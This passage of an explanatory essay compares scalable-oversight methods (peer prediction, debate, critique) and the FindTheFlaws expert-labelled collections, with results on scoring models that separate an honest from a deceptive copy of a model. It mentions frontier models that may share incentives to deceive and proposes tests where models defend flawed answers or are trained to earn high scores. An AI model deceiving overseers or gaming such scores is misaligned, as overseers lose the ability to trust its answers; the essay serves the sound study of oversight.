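Proponents of peer prediction argue that it solves the central problem of scalable oversight because it doesn't need a judge as capable as the system being tested. The scoring model doesn't need the correct answer. It only has to estimate how much one answer helps predict another. According to Qiu and colleagues, the realistic alternative for the most capable models is human evaluation, which is slower and more expensive. They suggest comparing a new model with its predecessor to find out whether an apparent improvement is real or deceptive.

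The experiments with weak scoring models support this argument. But the method requires the peers, rather than the judge, to be knowledgeable. If the peers know much less than the system under test, their answers can't confirm what it alone has worked out. If they know as much, they are probably other frontier models, which share many of its errors and may have the same incentives to deceive.

A weak scoring model is not always the better choice, either. In one comparison, Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores of individual answers correlated with their correctness. The participants were models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

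| Size of scoring model | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than the judge with small models but worse with large ones. The largest judge had the highest correlation of all, so an overseer with a competent judge should use it. All the correlations are low. Comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label, the reason Qiu and colleagues give, explains only a small part of this, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.8.

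Another of their tests paired an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model. Across 36 combinations of scoring model and participant, the honest copy scored higher on 44 to 81% of questions, averaging 68%. Smaller scoring models were not consistently better in this test. Among the Qwen scoring models, the 7-billion-parameter model did best on average and the 3-billion-parameter model did worst. This is another reason to test scoring models on labelled examples first.

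In debate, two capable models argue opposite sides before a judge, and in critique, a model points out possible flaws in another's work. Unlike peer prediction, both methods give a weak overseer reasons to examine, and a single model can win the argument by finding a flaw that others missed. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) cites experiments in which judges identified the truth more often after a debate than after hearing one model assigned to a random side. However, both methods depend on the overseer being able to follow the argument and resist a persuasive falsehood. Peer prediction does not require this ability, but it is vulnerable to falsehoods that several models share. The methods could be combined by using debate to examine answers that receive low peer prediction scores.

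### Tests with known flaws

Researchers could measure how well the scores transfer to harder work by using solutions whose flaws experts have already located. Recchia and colleagues built five collections of this kind. Four cover medicine, science, mathematics and programming, and the fifth mixes law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each contains long solutions that experts have confirmed as correct or marked as flawed, nearly always with the location or nature of the error.

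Recchia and colleagues used the collections to test models as critics. On the medical questions, the best model identified the actual error in 80% of flawed solutions, while a single clinician identified it in 34%. On the hardest task, which used arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reasons, the best model found the error 40% of the time and human experts 26%. Some models could detect that a solution was flawed but not explain why. GPT-4o, for example, matched stronger models at spotting flawed science solutions but was worse at explaining the errors. Overseers need to know about this difference because a detector that responds to style or length can also pick out flawed solutions without finding any flaw.

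To test peer prediction, researchers could have several models answer each question independently. A weaker model would then score the correct and the flawed solution against those answers without seeing the experts' labels. The science collection, GPQA Diamond Plus, has 191 solutions of each kind, so researchers could estimate an AUC to within about 0.06. That is precise enough to distinguish 0.77 from 0.544, but not 0.544 from guessing (0.5). The test would be demanding because one wrong step may change only a few words in a long solution. Researchers should also check whether a simple count of shared words does as well.

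Comparing the collections would help to isolate the effect of shared errors. Experts wrote the flawed science solutions, so models are unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes. Language models made the medical errors on their own, on questions chosen to be difficult for them. If the scores detected the experts' flaws but missed the models' own, shared errors would be the likely reason. The researchers could then replace some of the honest peers with models prompted to defend the flawed answer, to find out how many such models it takes to reverse the ranking.

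Recchia and colleagues warn that the flaws in their collections may not resemble those of a deceptive model, and that the leading models of 2025 already matched or beat their human baselines on most of the collections. The collections still suit experiments in which a deliberately weak model oversees a stronger one. Testing much harder problems would require new collections and experts who can find the flaws in them. Researchers could also train a model to earn high scores and repeat the test on its new answers, since a score that detects flaws in existing solutions may fail on solutions written to score well.
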